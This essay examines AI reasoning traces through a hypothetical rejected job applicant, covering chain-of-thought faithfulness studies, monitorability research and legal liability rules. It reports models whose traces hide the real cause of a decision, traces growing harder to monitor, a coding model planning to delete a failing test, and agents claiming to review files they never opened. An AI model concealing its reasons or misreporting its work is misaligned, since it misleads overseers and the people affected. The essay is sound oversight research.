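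Adding cognitive forcing, a step that makes people think before they continue, did not produce a reliable reduction. The comparison gives designers little reason to expect more effort to lead to better overrides, though it doesn't prove that the extra step was harmful. A short warning such as "the assistant has not seen the applicant's references" might be more useful to a recruiter than a box requiring a written justification.

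Arguing with the assistant may be a poor substitute for checking its advice. MIT Sloan describes a study, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, in which consultants challenged a language model's answers. The harder they pushed, the more strongly the model defended its answers. If the recruiter asked the assistant whether it was sure about Novak, a longer and more polished argument for rejecting her would not be evidence that the assistant was right.

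### Editing the reasoning

A user who can edit an AI's reasoning could correct a mistaken assumption without having to reject the whole recommendation. Pang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Reasoning*, built a prototype called Hippo that turns a trace into a tree of topics. Users can add, change or delete parts of the tree. When the reasoning depends on something the user may know, Hippo pauses to ask about it. The model then writes a new answer based on the edited reasoning.

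In Novak's case, a system like this might pause at "There could be an ordinary reason" and ask whether the recruiter knew of one. The assistant would then include the recruiter's private knowledge in its reasoning. This would solve the problem in the hiring experiment, where the recruiter had to choose between that knowledge and a persuasive argument that left it out.

The evidence so far comes from 16 people who asked for advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who kept eating their food. Each person used Hippo and a simpler display, and rated both from 1 to 7:

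| Rating | Simpler display | Hippo | Reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | Yes |
| Awareness of its assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | Yes |
| Confidence in their own decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | Yes, narrowly |
| Caution when reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 | No |

Both displays let people edit the reasoning, so the ability to edit can't explain the differences. The tree or the questions probably contributed more to them. With the simpler display, only four people added their own experiences or opinions, and one said they knew they could edit the text but didn't know where to start. Even with Hippo, people rarely changed anything unless prompted.

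The dilemmas had no correct answers, and the study did not measure overrides. Greater confidence could therefore mean that people made better decisions or only that they felt more attached to them. Seven people were more cautious when they used Hippo, and seven were less cautious. One of the less cautious participants trusted the final answer to reflect the feedback they had given. A user like this might be slower to notice if the model misinterpreted a correction.

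Questions can also lower people's opinion of the AI. One participant said that if the model needed to check with them so often, "I just felt that the model is not that good". A lower opinion could help a recruiter who relies too much on the assistant. But answering several questions on each of forty applications would take most of an afternoon, and the recruiter might start skipping questions.

Okoone reports that the competition study's researchers suggest the alternative of showing reasons to accept as well as reasons to reject. This resembles the arguments for and against that helped people judge exam answers, but the researchers have not tested it with competition screeners.

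All of these remedies require the AI to wait for the user. In *Assistant or Actor*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an AI agent that can send emails and change files. For a task that involved emailing a professor, the students rated their trust at 3.10 out of 5 on average, and their wish for the agent to ask before acting at 4.65. Students regretted actions the agent took without a preview, even when they thought the result was good. If Novak's assistant had sent the rejection email itself, the recruiter would have been too late to overrule it, even after reading all of its reasoning.

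## What a reasoning trace reveals about why the AI acted

Correcting an assumption in the assistant's trace can help an applicant like Novak only if the assumption affected the recommendation. Under the path model, people judge an intentional act by the agent's reasons, so their blame can also be misplaced if the reasons in the trace didn't affect the recommendation. Someone who thinks the assistant rejected Novak because it had forty applicants to get through, and blames it for that, is mistaken if the number of applicants played no part.

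Faithfulness is how well a trace reports what produced the model's answer. A trace can be easy to follow and still be unfaithful, so *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores traces on whether people can read them and whether they contain all the necessary steps, and treats faithfulness separately. "The role requires recent experience, and Novak has a fourteen-month gap" is a clear argument for rejecting her, but it is unfaithful if the assistant would have advanced a man with the same gap.

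### Planting a reason

Nobody can look up the true reason for a model's answer, so researchers plant one. The hint test has four steps:

1. The researchers ask a model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
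4. They check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

faithfulness rate = changed answers whose trace acknowledges the hint ÷ all answers the hint changed

If a hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and the trace acknowledges the hint in 10 of those 40, the rate is 25 percent. *CRoS* (2026), a study of how to train more faithful models, uses a stricter version that includes only questions the model gets right without the hint. The questions are open-ended so that the model is less likely to guess the hinted answer.

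In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported early results in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The rate was 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Overall, the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of cases, ranging from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The type of hint also made a large difference:

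| What the hint claimed | Answers it changed | Trace acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

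The lowest figure may be too low. The hint about a previous answer changed only about one answer in nine, and some of those changes may have had nothing to do with what the hint said, because almost any change to a prompt can alter a model's answer. The test would count the traces in those cases as unfaithful.

The results also depend heavily on the test and the marking method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test and 39 percent in Anthropic's, partly because Young's hints were more explicit. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3 percent when Young's main judge, another AI model, assessed whether the trace had relied on the hint. It scored 98.9 percent under a second method, which accepted any text matching certain phrases and passed the remaining cases to AI judges. Readers of Novak's trace face a similar problem, because a trace can mention her employment gap even if the gap didn't determine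 the decision.

Young also searched the traces and final answers for keywords related to the hints, which appeared in about 87.5 percent of the traces and 28.6 percent of the answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it in the answer. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the prompt asked only for a choice of answer and a short reply would naturally leave the hint out. Still, a person who sees only the answer misses a lot of relevant information.

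### Newer models

Researchers learn less from hint tests when models ignore the hints. The LessWrong post *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes Anthropic system cards saying that newer Claude models use the hints much less. In one, Anthropic says it doesn't "currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". The post is more optimistic about the tests. A model that ignores planted hints is harder to mislead, but that doesn't show that its traces report its other reasons accurately.

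Researchers increasingly study monitorability instead. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as how well people can use a system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A trace can help them do this even if it leaves out some of the model's reasons.

In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control the content of their traces. Models that predicted text better during initial training and models with certain designs were better at unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the trace. Wang and colleagues call these measures imperfect proxies for monitorability but expect models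 to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a similar trend in tests of models before release.

A model can have both of the abilities that Wang and colleagues measured and still write a faithful trace. An assistant that could reject Novak without writing any reasoning might still write down its real reason. But its trace would be weaker evidence of why it acted than a trace from a model that had to work through the decision in writing.

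### Hiring decisions with one detail changed

Hints are artificial, and models can seem much more faithful on ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models answered "yes" to both and gave reasons each time. The rate of such unfaithful reasoning was as high as 13 percent for some models, but only 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. These rates are not comparable with those from hint tests, which count only answers that a hint has changed.

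In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to Novak's. Seven models read 1,336 pairs of résumés and job descriptions and decided whether to interview each candidate. The researchers made two versions of each application that differed in one respect, such as the candidate's name and pronouns. They looked for details that reliably shifted a model's decisions but were cited in its reasoning in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

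Gender was such a detail for five of the seven models, and all five favoured women. Five models also favoured candidates with Black-sounding names. These effects were usually 3 to 5 percentage points. The results show that a model's reasoning can leave out something that affects which candidates it picks for interview. They give no reason to think that an assistant would reject Novak for being a woman, and the study covered only software engineering jobs.

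In one of the study's loan applications, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, although the finances were identical. In the reasoning for one version, the applicant's debts were too serious to overlook, while in the other, good credit outweighed them. Either argument would seem reasonable to someone who saw only one version. Across the cases where religion changed the decision, the reasoning cited it 12.4 percent of the time.

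Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mentioned demographic details more often. It included one race-related factor in 67.5 percent of ordinary responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. But it sometimes mentioned a detail only to call it irrelevant, and a model can still be influenced by a detail that its reasoning calls irrelevant.

Asking a model for reasons may also change its decision. Arcuschin and colleagues found smaller biases than an earlier hiring study did, which they say fits that study's finding that written reasoning reduces bias. But *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 4,100 résumés, found that asking for explanations may amplify bias. A company that turns on reasoning therefore can't assume that the model's recommendations will stay the same.

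### Whether a trace is reasoning

Researchers from several competing AI companies argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that overseers can search reasoning traces for signs that a model intends to misbehave, although some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. *Monitoring Monitorability* provides some evidence for this, finding that monitors that could read traces caught misbehaviour better than those that saw only the model's actions. If a coding model's trace includes a plan to delete a failing test, an engineer has good reason to check the code, even if the trace leaves out much of what the model was doing.

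This view is strongest for hard tasks. A model that can't solve a problem without intermediate text has to do some of its reasoning in that text. A yes-or-no decision on a short job application may not need intermediate text, so the argument is weaker for Novak's trace. Even when a model needs its trace, the trace need not contain all the information the model uses, as Arcuschin and colleagues point out.

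Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University rejects the idea that a trace is a record of thought. Palod and colleagues, from that group, object to treating traces as "provenance explanations", or accounts of where an answer came from. They cite experiments in which traces led to correct answers without having to make sense to a reader. On this view, the intermediate tokens can help even if their English meaning is irrelevant. Lack and colleagues conclude that people should be actively discouraged from asking models to give users reasons.

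*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) takes a position in between, describing a trace as something a model learns to produce because it helps with the answer, so its content depends on training. The researchers weakened the monitorability of several models, then largely restored it with further training. If training can make traces more or less informative, there may be no general answer to whether they show a model's reasoning. A reviewer would need evidence about the particular model and the kind of decision.

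Much of the disagreement comes from what people want to use traces for. A signal that is often wrong can still help someone monitoring thousands of tasks, because a false alarm only leads to a second look, but someone assigning blame for Novak's rejection needs to know what caused that one decision. Kambhampati's group could be wrong about whether traces help with monitoring and still be right that this trace doesn't establish why the assistant rejected her.

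### What summaries and training can remove

Most recruiters would see a summary at best, so they can miss a real cause because the trace omits it or because the summary drops it. If the trace mentions a real influence 70 percent of the time and the summariser keeps half of those mentions, the reader would see the influence in 35 percent of cases. The one-half figure is invented, and the research described here doesn't measure how often commercial summaries drop such details.

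A summary can also keep a reason but make it sound more respectable. "Gaps like this are usually childcare" could become "I considered whether the applicant was likely to stay." A recruiter who read only the second sentence would have no reason to suspect discrimination. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-OSS models show users a commentary that is separate from the intermediate tokens, and suggest that it might be written after the answer, which would make it a post-hoc explanation.

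Training could remove the sentence from the trace itself, sparing the developer the extra blame that a discriminatory reason brings. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that training a model on how its reasoning looks could make the reasoning less faithful. Even training only the final answers to look good may affect the trace, because some of the same parts of the model produce both. The assistant could then stop writing about childcare but still mark down mothers.

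### Four versions of Novak's rejection

An unfaithful trace could misdirect blame. Suppose Novak's rejection has two possible causes. In the innocent case, the assistant rejects her because she lacks recent payroll experience, and it would have rejected a man with the same record. In the discriminatory case, it assumes that a woman with an employment gap has children and will leave, and it would have advanced the man. The trace can give either reason, regardless of which is true.

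| Reason in the trace | Real cause | Who might be wrongly blamed | Who might be wrongly excused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent | Innocent | Nobody for discrimination | Nobody for discrimination |
| Innocent | Discriminatory | Novak, for not explaining the gap | The developer, the employer or both |
| Discriminatory | Innocent | The developer and employer, for a discriminatory recommendation | Whoever required recent experience |
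| Discriminatory | Discriminatory | The developer or employer, if the other introduced the assumption | Whichever company introduced it |

A decision can be bad even when the trace shows an innocent reason and the actual cause was also innocent. The employer may have set a pointless requirement, and the recruiter could have called Novak. People who read the trace can argue about those failures with roughly the right facts.

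The most worrying case is a discriminatory decision with an innocent-looking trace, because nobody has a reason to investigate it. Readers would probably see a strict rule and an applicant who failed to explain herself. They might fairly blame the recruiter for not calling her, but they would miss the role of the companies that built and deployed the assistant. The hiring results from Arcuschin and colleagues suggest this can happen, although they show it across many applications and not for any particular one.

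If the trace were discriminatory but the recommendation had an innocent cause, readers would blame the developer and employer for discrimination that didn't affect the recommendation. Those companies would still deserve criticism for a product that writes such things about applicants. The sentence about childcare might also have influenced the recruiter. If the recruiter would have called Novak but decided against it after reading that sentence, discrimination did contribute to her rejection, through the person who was supposed to check the assistant.

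If both are discriminatory, readers are right about what went wrong but may blame the wrong company. The trace may not show whether the assumption came from the developer's training or from an instruction the employer wrote, such as "avoid candidates likely to take leave".

### How much an innocent trace should reassure a reviewer

Suppose the employer asks someone to review 100 rejections, and discrimination caused 10 of them. Suppose also that when discrimination is the cause, the trace reveals it 12.4 percent of the time, as in the loan example, and that the traces for the other 90 rejections look innocent. The reviewer would find about one of the 10 discriminatory rejections. The other nine or so would be among the 99 with innocent traces, so a rejection with an innocent trace would still have about a 9 percent chance of being discriminatory, compared with 10 percent before the reviewer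 read the trace.

If traces revealed the cause 70 percent of the time, close to the average in Young's test, about three of the 93 rejections with innocent traces would be discriminatory. The chance that a rejection with an innocent trace was discriminatory would therefore fall to about 3 percent. How much an innocent trace should reassure a reviewer depends on how often traces reveal the cause, which the reviewer probably doesn't know. These figures also assume the reviewer notices every discriminatory sentence, but people often miss flaws in traces.

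A discriminatory trace is more useful to a reviewer because it is a clear reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove that the assistant discriminated against Novak. The reviewer can also compare the trace with her application. If the trace contains a false statement about her experience, that would be a fault whether or not it changed the result.

### Records a reviewer can check

The reviewer should start with the model version and what the assistant received, including Novak's application, the job description and the employer's instructions. An instruction to reject anyone with an employment gap of more than twelve months would explain a lot, and the trace might not mention it. The reviewer also needs the original trace, if the developer makes it available, and a record of what appeared on the recruiter's screen.

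Logs can show whether an AI did what it reported doing. *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI agents by asking them to review collections of files and comparing their reports with records of their actions. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those runs it didn't tell the user. If Novak's assistant claimed to have considered her certificate, a log could show whether it had opened the file.

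To find out whether a particular fact mattered, the reviewer can change it and run the assistant again. Researchers used this method on human employers long before they used it on AI. As *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) recounts, Bertrand and Mullainathan reported in 2004 that résumés with White-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than identical ones with Black-sounding names. For Novak, the reviewer could run each of these versions 20 times:

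- the original application
- the same application with a man's name and pronouns
- the same application with a different woman's name
- the same application with a sentence explaining that she was caring for a parent

Suppose the assistant rejects the original 18 times, the version with another woman's name 17 times and the version with a man's name 6 times. That would be strong evidence that gender affected this recommendation, whatever the trace contained. If it also rejected the man's version 17 times, gender probably made little difference. The results for the version that explains the gap would show whether a phone call could have changed the recommendation.

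Twenty runs can reveal a large effect but are too few to reliably detect a bias of 3 to 5 percentage points, because chance alone could produce a difference of 10 or 15 points when a decision is close. Arcuschin and colleagues used between 766 and 2,500 applications to test each detail. A company could run a similar test on its past applicants. But a small average bias would not show that gender decided Novak's case, since the assistant would have rejected most of the same people whatever their gender.

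It is also hard to change only one fact. A name can suggest ethnicity, age or class as well as gender. Tan, Khoo and colleagues found that models could infer gender from hobbies and activities even after résumés had been anonymised. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42 percent of the details they had planned to test because the edits might have changed something else. The reviewer should therefore try several names and check the rest of the application for other clues to gender.

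With an open model, the reviewer can change the trace instead of the application. Young describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut traces short or added mistakes to them, then checked whether the model's answer changed. A reviewer could delete the sentence about forty applicants from Novak's trace and have the model continue from there several times. If it still rejected her every time, that sentence probably wasn't necessary for the recommendation, though the model might have relied on the same fact without writing it down.

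These tests can only explain the assistant's recommendation. To find out why the recruiter followed it, the reviewer would need to know whether the recruiter had opened the trace and, ideally, what the recruiter thought of Novak before seeing it.

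## Reasoning traces and legal liability

Even if everyone who read the trace agreed that the assistant chose to reject Novak, no court could order it to pay her. An AI system is not a legal person, so unlike a human or a company, it cannot itself own money, owe duties or be sued. Novak would have to sue the recruiter, the employer or one of the companies that developed the assistant. She would probably sue a company, because employers generally are liable for what their staff do at work and have more money than a recruiter.

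Some scholars propose making AI systems legal persons to address the "responsibility gap". Lima and colleagues (2022) describe this gap as the worry that a system that keeps learning may act in ways nobody controls or could have predicted, so it seems unfair to blame any human. Critics reply that punishing something that can't suffer is pointless. In *Till I can get my satisfaction*, a review of research on the public's wish to punish AI, Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) also cite the objection that companies could use the AI's legal status to offload their own responsibility.

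### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights and applied. The airline refused because its policy excluded applications after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with that policy.

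In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity", which Rivers called "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02.

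The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's summary of an argument that Air Canada never explained. A BBC report later presented it as the airline's own words, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI and liability, repeats that version. The case therefore shows less about companies' willingness to blame their AI than its fame suggests, and other courts don't have to follow it.

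Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and Rivers didn't need any to hold the airline responsible. Even if the chatbot had produced a trace that referred to the policy page and then gave the 90-day answer anyway, the airline would still have been responsible for that answer. The trace would probably have made the airline's position worse by showing that its system had the correct policy.

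Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this argument and described the bill as a precaution. The Assembly gave the bill final approval by 78 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

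The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), as enacted, leaves defendants free to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had objected that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about AI. If Novak sued in California, her employer couldn't cite the line "so I'll reject her" to argue that the assistant was responsible. But it could use the same trace to argue that nobody could have foreseen such reasoning, or that the developer was more at fault. The argument that the AI acted by itself is similar to the argument that nobody could have predicted what it did, and courts will have to decide where to draw the line between them.

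### Negligence and the missing phone call

A negligence claim concerns how someone behaved. The claimant usually has to establish four things:

- The defendant owed her a duty of care.
- The defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have.
- She would not have suffered the loss without that failure.
- The loss was of a kind that the defendant could have foreseen.

The raw trace helps Novak with the second and fourth, because it mentions both the possible mistake and a cheap way to check. The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula for weighing such precautions in 1947. A person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution and

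cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

Suppose a call costs the employer €10 of the recruiter's time and has a 5 percent chance of preventing a mistaken rejection that would cost the applicant €4,000. The call prevents an expected €200 of harm, twenty times its cost. The trace doesn't change these figures, but it makes it hard for the employer to claim that the precaution was too obscure to think of.

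Much would then depend on what the recruiter could have read. If the trace was on the screen beside the recommendation, the employer had a warning. If it was in a closed panel, Novak's lawyer would argue that a reasonable recruiter would have opened it, and the employer's lawyer would reply that nobody can read forty traces in an afternoon. If the employer never turned on the trace display, the warning may have existed only on the developer's computers. A court could still find the employer careless for using a screening tool without any way of checking its advice.

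In Air Canada's case, Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to double-check one part of the airline's website against another. A recruiter's position is different because checking applications is part of the job.

Novak's biggest problem would be establishing a duty of care. Employers don't generally owe job applicants a duty to assess them carefully, and courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses. She would also have to prove that a phone call would probably have got her the job.

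Physical harm would make the claim much stronger. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant writes in its reasoning trace, "I could send her for a scan, but the queue is long, so I'll mark this as routine." A nurse follows the recommendation, and the delay injures the patient. The hospital owed the patient a duty of care, the loss is a physical injury, and the trace records the precaution that would have prevented it.

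### Product liability and expected safety

Under product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) explicitly extends these rules to software, including AI. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

An AI's apparent freedom to choose does not excuse its manufacturer under the European Union directive. According to the recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm.

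However, the directive would probably not help Novak. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. According to the recitals, discrimination and purely financial loss don't trigger liability by themselves. If the rejection had led to medically recognised depression, that could count as an injury, and she could claim for income she lost because of it. She would still have to show that the assistant was unsafe, and a tool that is just bad at choosing payroll clerks is probably not unsafe in the directive's sense.

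The injured hospital patient has a better case. The trace suggests that the system identified the need for a scan and weighed it against the length of the queue, a trade-off that patients might not expect. The manufacturer could reply that even a safe system sometimes makes mistakes. It couldn't defend itself by arguing that the nurse saw the danger in the trace, because under the directive a warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe.

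If the assistant runs on another company's model, the model is arguably a component, and its developer can also be liable. The developer is not liable if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. A line in the trace such as "the system instructions reserve scans for urgent cases" could therefore support the developer's defense and weaken the position of the company that wrote those instructions.

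Compensation under the directive also works differently from the blame ratings in experiments. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the patient can recover the full amount from any of them. The nurse's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes, so a reader who shifts blame from the company to the nurse doesn't change the patient's compensation. But the patient's own fault can reduce the payment, so a line such as "she didn't mention any chest pain" might cost her money, especially if it is untrue and nobody checks it.

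The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and EU countries must have them in national law by 9 December. The 1985 directive still covers older products. A substantially modified product counts as new, even if the modification is a software update. Replacing the model behind an assistant might qualify as a substantial modification if it changes the product's purpose or increases its risks in a way the manufacturer hadn't assessed.

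### Discrimination and the rejected alternative

Novak's most natural claim is under discrimination law. It prohibits direct discrimination, in which an employer treats someone worse because of a characteristic such as sex, and indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule disadvantages a group without adequate justification. American lawyers call these disparate treatment and disparate impact.

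The raw trace contains no sign of direct discrimination. If it had included the sentence "gaps like this are usually childcare", Novak would have an obvious piece of evidence. In the EU, if a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. The sentence about childcare might be enough to shift the burden of proof in this way, even if it had no influence on the recommendation. The employer could respond by running the application again with a man's name, but only if it still had access to the same model.

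The indirect claim is based on the rule of rejecting people with recent career gaps. Women take more career breaks than men to care for relatives, so the rule will probably exclude more women. The employer would have to justify requiring recent experience. Even if it does, a claimant can still win under Title VII, the main American law on discrimination at work, by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer's needs and that the employer refused to adopt.

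The phone interview looks like such an alternative. A trace that shows the assistant considering an option and rejecting it probably matters more here than anywhere else in the law. But the legal test concerns the employer's general practice, and one line in one of forty traces hardly amounts to a refusal by the company. If the assistant had suggested and dismissed a call in hundreds of traces, and managers had access to them, Novak's lawyers could argue that the employer knew of a fairer method and did not adopt it.

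Neither kind of claim requires anyone to decide whether the assistant made a choice. In an indirect claim, the employer's intentions don't matter either.

The developer may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant is suing the maker of screening software used by many employers. In 2024, a federal court in California let him proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Under this theory, employers delegated part of their hiring to Workday, a legal person, by using its software. In 2025, the court also allowed an age discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants.

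### Rights to oversight and explanation

The EU's AI Act classes hiring tools as "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Showing recruiters a trace might help them understand the system's limits. But in the hiring experiment, people who read an AI's reasoning overrode it slightly less often, so a visible trace doesn't prove that oversight is effective.

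Article 14 doesn't yet apply to the tool that rejected Novak. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for hiring tools and other systems on the same list because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The requirements were due in August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

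Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions the right to have the deployer explain what role a high-risk AI played in the decision and what the decision's main elements were. The right covers decisions that a human made based on an AI's output, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out, and Novak's rejection was such a decision.

It is unclear whether she could use this right yet. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable, which delays the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III but doesn't mention Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify hiring tools as high-risk are among those delayed. An employer could plausibly argue that no hiring tool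 will count as high-risk until December 2027.

An older right to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that such customers can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a formula isn't enough, but it might be enough to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or regulator, which weighs the two sides' interests.

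A reasoning trace would be easier to read than a formula, but it could still fail this standard if it doesn't show what produced the result. Running Novak's application again with the gap explained would come closer to what the court described. She would have difficulty invoking the right, though, because it concerns automated decisions and a recruiter made the final one. However, in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court treated a credit score as a decision in itself when a lender relied heavily on it. The assistant's recommendations might also count as decisions if a recruiter accepts nearly all of them.

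### What a trace can prove

A trace is much better evidence of what people at the company could have known than of why the assistant made its recommendation. If the line about the phone interview appeared on the recruiter's screen, the recruiter had a warning, whether or not the line influenced the model. To use the trace as evidence of the model's reasons, a lawyer would also need to show that it was faithful, which usually requires further tests.

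Courts already receive records of what chatbots wrote. Moffatt's main evidence was a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. In the United States, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* describes lawsuits by the families of two teenagers, Setzer and Adam, who died by suicide after forming intense attachments to chatbots. In its complaint against OpenAI, Adam's family quotes his conversations at length and alleges that the company's monitoring system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

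The flags are more like a reasoning trace than the other records are, because the user never saw them and the company could have. The family's argument depends on what OpenAI could have known, and it would be just as strong if nobody could explain why ChatGPT replied as it did. The two sides also drew opposite conclusions from the same long record.

In a copyright case in New York, news organisations and authors sought ChatGPT conversations as evidence of copying. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, and later that year ordered it to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations. Lawyers in a case like Novak's could request traces in the same way to look for a pattern across applicants.

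Under the EU's new product liability rules, a claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can also require the defendant to present it in an understandable form. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the tribunal applied a similar principle against the airline on a smaller point. The airline disputed Moffatt's figure for the reduced fare without producing its own, so the tribunal assumed that the airline's evidence wouldn't have helped it.

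Under these powers, a defendant only has to disclose evidence at its disposal, and three of the four developers whose products were compared withhold the raw trace from deployers. The company that sold the hospital its assistant might therefore have only a summary. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so the patient might need to sue the model's developer as well to get the trace.

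It is also possible that nobody kept the reasoning trace. A court can presume a defect when a product lacks logging that the law requires, but the AI Act's logging requirements for high-risk systems are in Chapter III, which has been delayed. Those requirements cover events in the system's operation and don't mention reasoning traces.

A readable trace could make a claim harder to prove. Under the directive, courts should presume a defect or a causal link when the claimant shows that it is likely but would face excessive difficulty in proving it, for example because she would have to explain the inner workings of an AI. A manufacturer that had disclosed a clear trace could argue that the trace removed this difficulty. The claimant would then need an expert to explain that even a clear trace may not reveal how the system reached its answer.

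### Jurors, settlements and legislators

The law decides who can be liable, but ordinary people's views can still affect who pays. *Human Attribution of Causality* notes that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, and its bank hacking experiments measured judgments similar to legal ones. Participants rated the user's ability to foresee the harm at 81 out of 100 when the user ordered the AI to hack, and at 42 when the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack. Jurors who thought this way might find a user or deployer not liable because the harm seemed unforeseeable, even though no one could collect damages from the AI. Some of the drop is justified, since only the first user asked for a crime.

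Participants also estimated how likely the harm would have been without each party, which is similar to the legal test of whether a loss would have happened anyway. In the version where the AI chose to hack, they put the likelihood at 19 out of 100 without the AI and 41 without the user, apparently because they saw the user as easier to replace. A defendant's lawyer might encourage the same view by reading "so I'll reject her" aloud to a jury.

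In many American states, jurors divide fault between the parties in percentages that add up to 100, and an AI can't be one of the parties. A juror who thinks the assistant deserves 30 percent of the blame has to assign that share to someone else. Participants in these experiments didn't face this constraint. Meier and colleagues found that blame for a machine can reduce blame for a human, but a study would need a verdict form that leaves out the machine to show who receives its share. The developer is the obvious candidate, though a recruiter who ignored a visible warning might be another.

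Mock jurors have been harsher on radiologists who missed something an AI had found, which suggests that an AI's output can sway a verdict against a human. But the mock jurors weren't reading reasoning traces, and real jurors also hear a judge's instructions and deliberate together.

Most civil cases end in a settlement, and the parties negotiate partly based on what they guess a jury would do. An embarrassing trace could therefore raise the price of a settlement even if no court decides what the trace means. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Setzer's family and others. Settlement terms are usually confidential, so researchers can't easily tell how much any particular chat or trace affected them.

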